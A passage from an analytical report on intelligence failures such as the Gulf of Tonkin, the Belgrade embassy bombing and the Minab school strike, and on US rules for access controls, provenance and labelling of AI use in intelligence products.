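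Hanyok blames errors of analysis and a wish to support the navy's account, not secrecy rules. In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the NSA's policy director accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack but disputed some of his other statements. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

Secrecy made the mistakes harder to find. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the North's coast under a covert American programme, and a raid was under way on the night of 4 August. That raid might have explained the reference to "military operations", but only someone who knew about the programme could have suggested it. The crew of the *Maddox* apparently did not know about specific raids. McNamara did not mention that night's raid even in classified Senate hearings in 1968.

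Before those hearings, the NSA and the DIA were reluctant to let anyone use the intercepts because they feared revealing what they could still intercept in Vietnam. The senators eventually received a chronology that used six of 59 relevant intelligence reports, and all six could be read as signs of hostile intent. Many of the senators were sceptical anyway, but it was hard for them to ask for the other 53 reports without knowing they existed. The committee never published a final report, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Hanyok's study stayed secret until 2005. History News Network cites a *New York Times* report that senior NSA officials had feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

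Six weeks after the false attack, two more American destroyers reported another attack in the same waters. The Joint Chiefs ordered a search for wreckage, which found none, and Washington did not retaliate. Herrick had suggested the same search in August. A leader who can't see the intercepts can still ask whether anyone has found debris.

### When a model's access differs from its reader's

Suppose an agency lets a language model search every compartment, and an adviser with access to none of them asks what the missile brigade is doing. The model answers that combat preparation is likely, a judgment based partly on the relative's story. If the answer cites the handler's report, it exposes the source to someone who isn't cleared to know about him. If it omits the citation, the adviser can't trace the judgment, and neither can an analyst without access to the compartment.

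The agency could instead let the model search only reports the adviser is allowed to read. Suppose those reports put the chance of combat preparation at 64 per cent, or odds of 16 to 9. In a restricted report, an officer at the brigade's headquarters says the brigade has orders for an exercise. If that report has a likelihood ratio of a quarter, it would lower the odds to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. Because the model can't search it, the adviser still gets an estimate of 64 per cent, in a fluent paragraph with no sign that anything is missing.

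Another official with wider access could ask the same system the same question and get 31. The two officials would seem to disagree about the brigade, but only because they are allowed to read different material. The one with wider access might not be allowed to explain the difference.

A model can also give away a source without citing him. If only a dozen people knew that the commander had cancelled leave, a summary that mentions it would give the hostile state a short list of suspects. An overnight drop in an estimate from 64 to 31, with no new report that the adviser can see, suggests that restricted information has arrived. And if a system normally replies "no reports found" but replies "access denied" to a question about the brigade's headquarters, it has probably confirmed that the agency has a source there.

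People make similar slips, but a spy inside the agency could ask a machine hundreds of small questions without making a colleague curious. The machine can log every question, though, so security officers would have a better chance of noticing the pattern afterwards.

### Access checks and redacted records

The most direct technical solution is to check access during the search. Every stored passage carries a label with its restrictions. The software compares these labels with the user's permissions and gives the model only the passages that the user may see, so the model can't quote the others. This protects sources well, but it produces the misleading 64 per cent.

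Checking readers' access during a search also depends on restriction labels staying attached to the data through each processing step. A merged record normally takes the strictest restrictions of anything that went into it. If one radar contact in the launchers' track came from a highly restricted sensor, almost nobody could open the track, even if the other nine contacts were routine. The agency could keep a second version without the restricted contact, but then different readers would see different tracks. Checks during a search also can't protect restricted reports that the model learned in training, so the agency would need separate models for readers with different access.

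Another design gives the model everything and checks its answer before the reader sees it. The estimate can then reflect the officer's report about the exercise. But a filter that looks for names and code words could miss a revealing detail such as the cancelled leave. A human reviewer would catch more, but she would need access to all the compartments involved, and her review might take an hour when the leader has only a few hours.

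Agencies could also redact the provenance record but keep its structure. In place of the handler's report, the adviser might see this entry: "One restricted human source, two days old, independent of the other reports, points to an exercise." She could count the sources, notice that one contradicts the rest, and ask someone with access to explain. She couldn't check whether the source was independent, so she would have to trust whoever wrote the entry. The entry also reveals that a human source exists. An agency could protect the source further by removing the word "human", then the report's age, then what the evidence points to, but each deletion would make the entry less useful.

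A simpler measure is to include with every answer a notice listing the collections the system did not search. If the notice is always the same, it reveals nothing about particular sources, but readers will probably learn to skip it, as people skip standard warnings on other products. A notice that appears only when the system finds contrary evidence would be far more useful, but it would also reveal that the evidence exists to readers who aren't cleared to know.

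When the system finds restricted evidence that would substantially change an answer, it could instead send that second notice to an officer with access to the compartment. She could then decide whether to contact the adviser, brief the president or do nothing. This keeps the source fairly safe and gets the contradiction to someone who understands it. But it takes time, and the adviser would never know if the officer chose to do nothing.

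### The Senate's 2026 proposals on AI agents

In May 2026 American senators proposed rules on what AI agents may read in intelligence systems. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and can carry them out on data or computer systems. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Director of National Intelligence a year to review whether existing access controls are adequate for agents. Until then, the director could not let outside departments use the intelligence agencies' information in their own agents.

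The review would cover how agents identify themselves as non-human users, how they receive part of a person's access rights, and whether investigators can trace an agent's actions to the cleared person it was acting for. The director would then issue policy guidance. While preparing it, the director would have to consider requiring logs of agents' actions and inputs, but could decide not to.

These proposals are mainly about security and may not cover the tools most relevant to a leader's questions. The definition of an agent excludes systems that only produce information or advice for a person to act on, so it would probably exclude a chatbot that summarises reports about the brigade. A system that runs its own searches across several databases before writing the summary is harder to classify.

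A separate provision comes closer to addressing the adviser's problem. It would require the director to explain, in a report to Congress on AI used for lethal targeting, whether and how users learn about a tool's limits, including which databases it can't reach. The provision wouldn't require anyone to tell users about those limits, but Congress would find out whether they are being told.

Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House Intelligence Committee had approved its own version of the annual intelligence bill by late July. The House and Senate therefore still had to agree on a text.

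### Reduced sharing inside the US government

Officials can also withhold intelligence from one another for reasons that have little to do with protecting sources. Banco and Landay reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (November 2026) that sharing across the government and with Congress had slowed and sometimes stopped. The Reuters article draws on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. It attributes the problem to disputes between agencies and accusations of leaking, and does not mention AI as a cause.

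The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, two officials said. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for work on subjects such as Iran and Russia, and five current and former officials said that none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Members of Congress briefly stopped receiving reports from Tulsi Gabbard's office after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. In late 2025, the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks during a dispute over the center's authority.

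The agencies dispute part of this. The CIA said it "participates fully" in joint assessments, and an ODNI official said that output had stayed close to past levels. Banco and Landay later updated their article to add that, according to one intelligence official, the CIA had recently begun co-writing some assessments again. Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats.

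Fewer joint assessments would give a leader fewer chances to see a dissent. Using AI to combine agencies' reports could make the loss harder to notice. If the FBI's reports stopped arriving, a language model at the counterterrorism center would keep using the older ones to answer questions. The Senate bill lists a possible remedy, a procedure for telling users when important changes to the underlying data might impair an AI agent.

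### Whether AI makes the barrier worse

AI arguably adds little to an old problem. People translated the North Vietnamese messages and chose six reports out of 59. German officials kept American officers from interviewing Curveball before the Iraq war. The disputes that Banco and Landay describe would have happened without language models. AI might even have helped in 1964, since a search of all 59 reports could have found the ones about the salvage work in seconds.

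But a model given only the six-report chronology would have written a confident account of an attack, and a senator reading it would have had no reason to suspect that 53 other reports existed. An experienced analyst usually has some idea which compartments she can't access. She can tell a briefer that "the human-source people may have something on this", and a good briefer will then ask them. If she relies on a tool without understanding what it can access, she may no longer know what to warn the briefer about.

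AI probably does little to change how much secrecy rules withhold, but it can make the gaps much harder to notice. The effect should be smallest for a president, who can order an agency to open any compartment, and larger for the advisers and analysts who would have to tell the president that there was a compartment to open. It also depends mostly on how the system is designed. If the system lists what it did not search, an adviser would be about as well informed about the gap as she was before AI, provided that she reads the list and knows whom to call.

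## Outdated data in the Belgrade and Minab strikes

An adviser with access to every compartment can still get the wrong answer if the records are out of date. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in February 2026 a missile strike, almost certainly American, hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. In both cases, the review process did not catch outdated information. The Belgrade error involved no AI, so it is a useful comparison for Minab, where officials disagree about how much AI contributed.

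### How the CIA mistook an embassy for an arms agency

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. The CIA proposed a strike on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The Independent, this was the only target the CIA nominated during the war.

The fullest public account of the error is Tenet's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the CIA director's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee that July. The CIA had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the military needed coordinates. In mid-April, officers consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None showed the directorate or the embassy's current location. One officer then estimated the directorate's position with a technique that soldiers learn for locating distant objects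 from known points. The technique is too imprecise for aiming bombs, and the officer picked out the embassy, which was about 300 metres from the directorate.

CIA officials reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file sent to the military therefore contained no warning that the location was an estimate. Reviewers at the US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate.

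One of the database checks compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database. The two sets matched, but an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the database's coordinates while working on the same target. Tenet called this process circular.

Another check was a search of databases for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Several databases agreed because nobody had updated any of them, even though American diplomats had visited the new embassy, some intelligence staff knew where it was, and a 1997 report gave the correct address. Tenet explained that the agencies built the databases to catalogue targets, and an embassy is not a target. Satellite images didn't help either, because they showed no flags or seals on the building.

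### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer nearly exposed the mistake. He had no role in choosing targets and heard about the proposal by chance, but he remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples responsible for the target about the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for two days of training.

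He came back on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the building was on that night's target list. He couldn't reach the officer he had spoken to before. Another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but the officers in Europe later said they thought he meant it was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. The bombs fell shortly afterwards.

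People disagreed about who was to blame. The New York Times reported in 1999 that the CIA's inspector general had found that the officer's concerns went unheeded. Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, thought it looked like a simple miscommunication after the committee interviewed people at both ends of the calls. Either way, the question never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the strike. The officer thought the CIA had the wrong building, but he didn't suspect it was an embassy.

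Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that stopping the bombing in this way would not have shown that the system worked. He was right, because stopping it would have depended on one man's memory of something he had read years before.

### The crisis with China

The bombing killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. Crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy for days while the ambassador and his staff stayed inside, and rioters in Chengdu set fire to the US consul's residence. China suspended military contacts with the United States and talks on human rights and arms control. An American official testified to Congress on 27 May that the United States was still recovering from the mob damage to its diplomatic buildings (*The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999).

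President Clinton apologised. On 17 June, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government the official explanation, which the State Department published as *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering* (1999). Many Chinese officials still suspected that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose. They now had to assess American intentions themselves, and they found an accident hard to believe because it meant that the country with the best satellites in the world had failed for three years to record an embassy's change of address.

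The two governments later agreed on compensation, and in 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. Nearly everything known about the error comes from the US government, which made it, but the House committee reviewed the original targeting documents and accepted the main points of its account.

### What hit the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the school. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182.

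The building had once been part of the base. Workers had apparently walled it off and converted it into a school between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Bloomberg found in commercial satellite images that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and that a football pitch and playground markings were visible in 2018. The military label in American databases had therefore been wrong for at least eight years and perhaps as many as thirteen. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

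The New York Times (2026) assembled satellite images and verified videos that show severe damage from a precision strike at about the time missiles hit the base. By June, the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes there. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. President Trump blamed Iran in March. In July, he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but also suggested, without evidence, that AI might have generated images of American missile fragments at the site.

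American responsibility is therefore about as well established as it can be without an official admission. How the mistake happened is less certain, because most of the explanation comes from anonymous officials. Two people briefed on the military's early findings told CNN in March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the target's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The New York Times and The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same. The matching reports support this account, but some of the same officials may have spoken to more than one outlet.

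### Warnings that reportedly went unheeded

The most serious claim is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. CNN had reported this earlier, and Cohen repeats it in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN article from July 2026. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

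An analyst had also noticed changes at the site in 2019, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who built the strike plan never saw them. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had meanwhile shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's teams reviewed the site before the strike.

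A former senior defence official explained that such an old record can survive because specialists may designate a building as a possible target years in advance, and nobody has to look at it again until commanders are considering a strike. This practice is a reasonable way to save work. Tenet told Congress in 1999 that keeping databases current for every city in the world was impossible. But the practice makes the final review essential, and the sources say commanders skipped that review in Minab's case.

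### What part Maven and Claude played

Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor. By September, more than 100,000 people in the US military were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours. Some users also expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions, although it isn't clear why. If that is accurate, they were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had built into it.

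Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Even if Palantir is right, users may have trusted Maven too much. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some problems. So software could have done the check that users thought Maven was doing, at least for some kinds of error.

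In March, officials had told The New York Times that they thought the mistake was an ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. That is compatible with the later reports of over-reliance. The record was wrong long before anyone put it into Maven, and people can bomb the wrong building without AI, as happened in Belgrade. Maven most likely contributed by moving a bad record through the process faster, among people who thought the software had checked it. It is harder to explain why users expected alerts and got none while commanders reportedly saw alerts and bypassed them. Perhaps they were different people looking at different screens, but no official has publicly explained the discrepancy.

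There is less evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. heise online's early analysis, *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, suggested that no chatbot had played a decisive part. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Lineage records might show whether it had one, but only if the military kept them and lets investigators read them.

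### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls for its release. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

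Analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. One of them blamed "damage control". A similar review in 2025 had undercut Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Another official said that the independent investigation replaced the review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed more study.

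Whatever the reason, commanders kept striking Iran without the full lessons of the Minab strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result of a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it.

### What dates on the records would have shown

Suppose every record had carried two dates, one for when somebody entered it and one for when somebody last verified it against fresh evidence. The exact entries are not public, but the published accounts suggest roughly this:

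| Record | Entered | Last verified | What a reviewer would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms agency in Belgrade | April 1999 | Never | The location was new and nobody had confirmed it |
| Chinese embassy | 1996 or earlier | Before the move in 1996 | The address was at least three years old |
| Military building in Minab | Years before the strike | Probably before the conversion | The label was about a decade old |

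A date of entry alone would have been misleading in Belgrade. The record for the arms agency was only weeks old, but the method used to produce it was weak. Tenet drew this lesson when he told Congress that people who propose targets in cities should explain how sure they are of the location and how they established it.

The dates in the embassy's record would have helped only a reviewer who opened it, and nobody had a reason to. The search for sensitive sites covered the area near the target, but the system listed the embassy at its old address, four miles away. The search found nothing, and the empty result didn't show how old the data was. Reviewers would have needed a warning that nobody had checked the system's list of Belgrade's embassies since before 1996.

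In Minab, some form of date warning seems to have existed already, but commanders could apparently bypass it without anyone rechecking the site. A stronger rule would block a strike until someone has looked at a recent image, or at least require a named officer to accept the risk. Marking a target list as AI output would not have revealed the problem, because the site's label was already out of date before the software used it.

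Verification also has to mean comparing the data with a source outside the database. The reviewers who checked one set of coordinates against a copy of itself could honestly have entered "verified, May 1999", even though their check could not have shown that the coordinates were wrong.

Extra reviewers don't solve this if they all rely on the same data. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten targets on a list of 1,000 have dangerously outdated records. If three reviewers each use separate evidence and catch half of the errors that reach them, about one error gets through. If all three consult the database that contains the errors, all ten get through with three approvals each. Those approvals would probably still reassure a commander.

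The same thing could happen in the launcher case. Merging software might identify the vehicles outside the garrison partly from a database entry on which brigade lives there. The track would be timestamped this morning, even if the entry dated from 2019 and another brigade had since moved in. A leader could find this out by asking when and how someone last confirmed which unit was there.

### Buildings and intentions

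Both strikes were targeting errors about what a building contained. Someone could have checked by asking a diplomat who had visited the embassy or by looking at a recent photograph of the school. When judging intentions, however, an analyst can have current, accurate records of every launcher and still be wrong about the order its crew will receive.

Dates remain useful for judgments about intentions, but they are harder to interpret. A record of a building can stay accurate for decades, while a report on a leader's plans may be out of date within hours. Assumptions rarely have dates. If the warning about the launchers depends on a belief that this brigade leaves its garrison only for war, a leader should ask when an analyst last tested that belief. The last test might have been a year ago, when the brigade left for an exercise and returned, which would contradict the belief.

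## Labels and rules for disclosing AI use

Dates on records show how old the evidence behind an assessment is, but not what software has done with it. In the launcher case, a detector found the vehicles and no imagery analyst opened the picture. A leader who knew that would know to question the detection. Several US rules deal with telling readers about AI use, but they cover some kinds of intelligence much better than others. The White House almost certainly cancelled one of the strongest of these rules in June 2026.

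### Two products without human authors

In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, announced that it was putting a standard notice on products made by software. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the notice in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. A template around each product carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth suggested that no other US intelligence agency was doing this routinely.

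The template also includes a grid that shows what the software did, such as interpreting the image or only sending the product out. Software fills in the grid from information about the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what part the machine played so that they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions".

The agency would not release a picture of the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives an error rate, the conditions in which the software was tested, or a person to call. Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check a model's work on targeting and warning. The launcher report is a warning, so a leader would want to know whether a person had checked the model's work, but it is unclear whether the grid has a place to record that.

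In 2026, the CIA said it had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years.

Semafor's short article does not give the report's subject, its readers or the model that wrote it, or explain what "without human involvement" covers. Somebody presumably chose the question, and somebody may have read the answer before it went out. A report that an experienced analyst had checked line by line would deserve more trust than one that went straight to its readers, but the phrase could describe both.

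If Ellis is right about the next two years, reports written entirely by software may remain a small minority. Far more will be like the launcher warning, in which software did several jobs and an analyst signed the result. A label only for reports written entirely by software would leave nearly all of these unlabeled.

### Citing an AI tool as a source

The most detailed American rule, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, treats AI as something to cite. ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 version that was not public. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers publicly available information, commercially available information and the intelligence that analysts derive from them.

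According to a Pangea Research guide for people who work with open sources, the standard requires enough detail for a reader to judge what an AI tool contributed. For a language model, the guide mentions the version, the prompt and any standing instructions. For image recognition, it mentions the training data, the accuracy rate and the score above which the analyst accepted a match. The guide mixes the standard's requirements with Pangea's own advice, so some of these details may be good practice rather than obligations. But Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, saying the guidance lets analysts cite a machine's judgments or scores and explain how the machine produced them.

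In the launcher case, an endnote could list the detector's score of 0.91 along with the software's version and test results. The analyst could then find out what the score meant before a briefer repeated it as a judgment about war.

The standard's example of a source descriptor for a language model is less helpful. Mason reproduces it in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a post on the blog of Babel Street, a company that sells data tools. The example names a fictional platform and quotes a prompt asking for a report on Beijing, in a formal tone, with citations from *National Geographic*. A source descriptor should help readers judge whether the answer was reliable, but this one shows only what the analyst asked for.

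The prompt is still worth having. "What is the brigade doing?" and "List the signs that the brigade is preparing for war" would probably produce very different paragraphs from the same reports. A leader who saw the second prompt would know that nobody had asked for signs of an exercise.

Under the standard, when a company resells other people's data, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes to the data. When a source changes quickly and has influenced a product's conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. A chatbot's answer would seem to count as a quickly changing source, since it may be different next week.

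MeriTalk reported that the standard applies to all-source products as well as those based only on open sources. But it deals with public and commercial information. An analyst who asked a commercial chatbot about past exercises would have to cite the chatbot. If an agency's own detector found the launchers in a secret satellite image, the standard probably would not apply, because the image is neither public nor for sale. The older sourcing directive, ICD 206, would still require the analyst to cite the image, but it has no special rules for the detector.

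### The duty to tell recipients

A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, covers secret intelligence. It requires agencies to tell recipients when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by the intelligence agencies' AI, and suggests a watermark as one way to do this. Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. Her successors made technical amendments to reflect President Trump's orders on diversity and gender, but kept the notice requirement.

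This duty is broad on paper, because it covers AI that influenced a product as well as AI that wrote one. But the directive doesn't define "substantially". Suppose the detector had only sorted a thousand images and ranked the one of the garrison first, and the analyst had identified the launchers herself. Without the software she might never have seen that image, and a different one might have shown the brigade unloading for an exercise. Two honest agencies could disagree about whether the AI's influence was substantial.

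Agencies need not notify recipients if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The notice duty also does not cover free public AI tools that analysts use on the same terms as everyone else. It applies to the American agencies' own AI, so it apparently would not cover a report that a foreign service translated or summarised with a model before passing it on.

Each of these exceptions is reasonable. For example, an agency could reveal a secret capability by admitting that software had recognised a voice. But together they mean that a leader can't safely take a missing label as proof that people did the work. The work might have used software that was secret, free, foreign or, as McMahon pointed out, unknown to the analyst who relied on it.

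Other provisions of ICD 505 would help someone question a product. Agencies must keep AI inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff must be able to challenge and reject what a tool recommends, and they remain responsible for the analysis. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206.

Most of this depends on the intelligence community's chief AI officer, whom the directive makes accountable for carrying it out. It is unclear whether anyone now holds that job, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

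### The 2024 framework and the 2026 memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued on 24 October 2024, was accompanied by the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for risky ones. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they included a warning that made this clear to readers.

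The framework's rule was narrower than ICD 505's duty, since it no longer applied once an analyst contributed some work of her own. But it was firmer, because it was a ban. The imagery agency's label looks like the kind of warning the framework required, although Whitworth did not give the framework as his reason. The framework was still in force when the CIA's machine-written report became public in April 2026. If the CIA circulated that report as analysis, it should have attached a warning.

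On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was issued alongside the 2024 memorandum to carry it out, so "associated guidance" very likely includes it.

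The new memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not require anyone to tell readers that software produced a report. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, complains that the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The loss of the warning to readers is a different problem, which has more to do with how well the government informs itself.

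The memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex for sensitive matters, both due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline. The annex could exist without any announcement, and it could contain a stronger duty to warn readers than the one that disappeared.

ICD 505 probably remains in force in the meantime. It cites laws as well as the 2024 memorandum, and its notice requirement does not depend on the framework. Other parts of the directive do depend on it, because agencies must base their risk rules on the framework's restrictions. The new memorandum requires agencies to bring their policies into line once the follow-up guidance is issued, so ODNI could rewrite or drop the notice requirement without asking Congress.

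### The Senate's bill

Congress could make some of these duties harder to remove. Six sections of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027, concern what a reader learns about AI or how well the government understands its risks.

Section 603 would turn most of ICD 203 into law. The bill uses "shall" where the directive mostly uses "should". Agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict them. The rule against stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence would remain only in the directive.

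The section would also newly require every all-source product to include a dedicated part explaining its sources, its uncertainties, its assumptions, the alternatives considered and any significant disagreement between agencies. A leader needs roughly this information to question a judgment. But products of fewer than 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt.

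Those items would still have to meet the standards themselves. Space in the daily brief is limited, and the president can ask the briefer questions. Still, a launcher warning might qualify for both exceptions, since it would be short, urgent and sent straight to the president. The agency could write the explanation anyway and give it to the briefer.

Section 603 does not mention AI. It requires a statement of "the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment", which assumes that a person wrote the product. A report like the CIA's has no such analyst. A model could supply a percentage, but that would be another model score. The agency would have to decide whether to print it, find a person willing to adopt the judgment, or leave the line blank.

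Section 703 comes closest to a general labelling rule, but it orders only a study, with no deadline. The chief AI officer would examine whether agencies should identify information that AI had "generated or materially modified", and how to keep that identification as information passes from one product to the next. ICD 505 already requires agencies to tell recipients about AI use, so the senators may doubt that agencies are complying, or may want labels that survive when information is copied or summarised. The committee's report, published on 5 August, describes the task as a review of the agencies' labelling policies, which fits either explanation.

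The study's wording is also narrower than the directive's. A detector that chose which image the analyst opened would have influenced her judgment without modifying any information. (Section 703 would also restrict AI agents' access to secret data, and would make agencies track incidents that compromise an AI system's security. A false answer from a system that was working normally might not count as an incident.)

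Section 706 is much stronger but covers only intelligence that could help with lethal targeting. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Director of National Intelligence would have to require labels on AI outputs used to produce such intelligence. Each label would identify the system or model, describe its task, and name a contact who could answer questions about its data and performance. The label would have to stay visible to everyone who later used the data on an intelligence system.

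*Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes this amendment as putting a mark on "all outputs from an AI system" that military personnel could see. The bill's text supports that description only for targeting, and only on the intelligence agencies' systems, so someone who received the same data on a purely military system might not see the mark.

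Under the limit to targeting, the merged track in the launcher case would need a label because the launchers' location would help someone plan a strike. A paragraph about whether the brigade was preparing for war might not need one, even though a president who believed it could decide to strike first.

Section 702 would order reviews of AI in lethal targeting, including how leading models could cause errors and where in the process they would do so. The resulting report to Congress would have to explain whether a person must check AI output before it circulates. Section 705 would require a classified report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on new uses of AI that agencies were considering. Both would help legislators ask better questions, but neither would add any information to the warnings that leaders read.

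Section 707 would fund research on how the agencies' use of AI could lead to unintended escalation. The scenarios include analysis that fails to weigh alternative explanations, automated sorting of images and intercepts, and uses too rushed for independent checks. All three appear in the launcher warning. Researchers would simulate some scenarios and look for remedies. They would have 90 days to begin and would have to brief Congress within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which could leave about three months for the work.

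### The House bill and the timetable

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026. It would establish the chief AI officer's post in law and, the committee says, "significantly" increase funding for the use of leading AI models. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises a statute that already gives such an officer duties, but Federal News Network reports that the post has no basis in statute. Both may be right if Congress assigned the duties without formally creating the post.

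ICD 505 and the Senate's proposed study both rely on that post, so filling it would matter for disclosure. Federal News Network's summary of the House bill does not mention labels, but the summary covers only five groups of provisions, so the bill could still contain a labelling rule.

The Senate bill has been on the Senate calendar since 20 May. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Negotiators also drop provisions. None of the major reforms to open-source intelligence in the previous year's House bill reached the final law. It would therefore be unwise to count on section 706 becoming law, and even less wise to count on the study in section 703 leading to a rule.

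### Britain and Australia

Neither Britain nor Australia appears to have published a duty like the one in ICD 505. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommended that the British government's professional head of intelligence assessment write guidance on communicating the uncertainty that AI adds. It is unclear whether that guidance exists. Britain has a standard under which central departments publish records of their algorithmic tools, but it has national security exemptions and is meant to inform the public, not ministers reading assessments.

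Australia's government-wide AI policy, which took effect in September 2024, required agencies to publish statements about how they use AI. It excluded the defence portfolio and the national intelligence agencies, although they could adopt parts of it voluntarily.

Britain and Australia may have secret rules that are stricter than anything the United States has published. The difference between their rules and American ones matters to an American leader mainly when an ally's report arrives. If a British or Australian service had used an AI model to translate the radio call about fuel trucks, the American notice duty would apparently not apply to that translation, and the service's own rules might not require a warning either. The American analyst would then have to think to ask the ally whether it had used AI.

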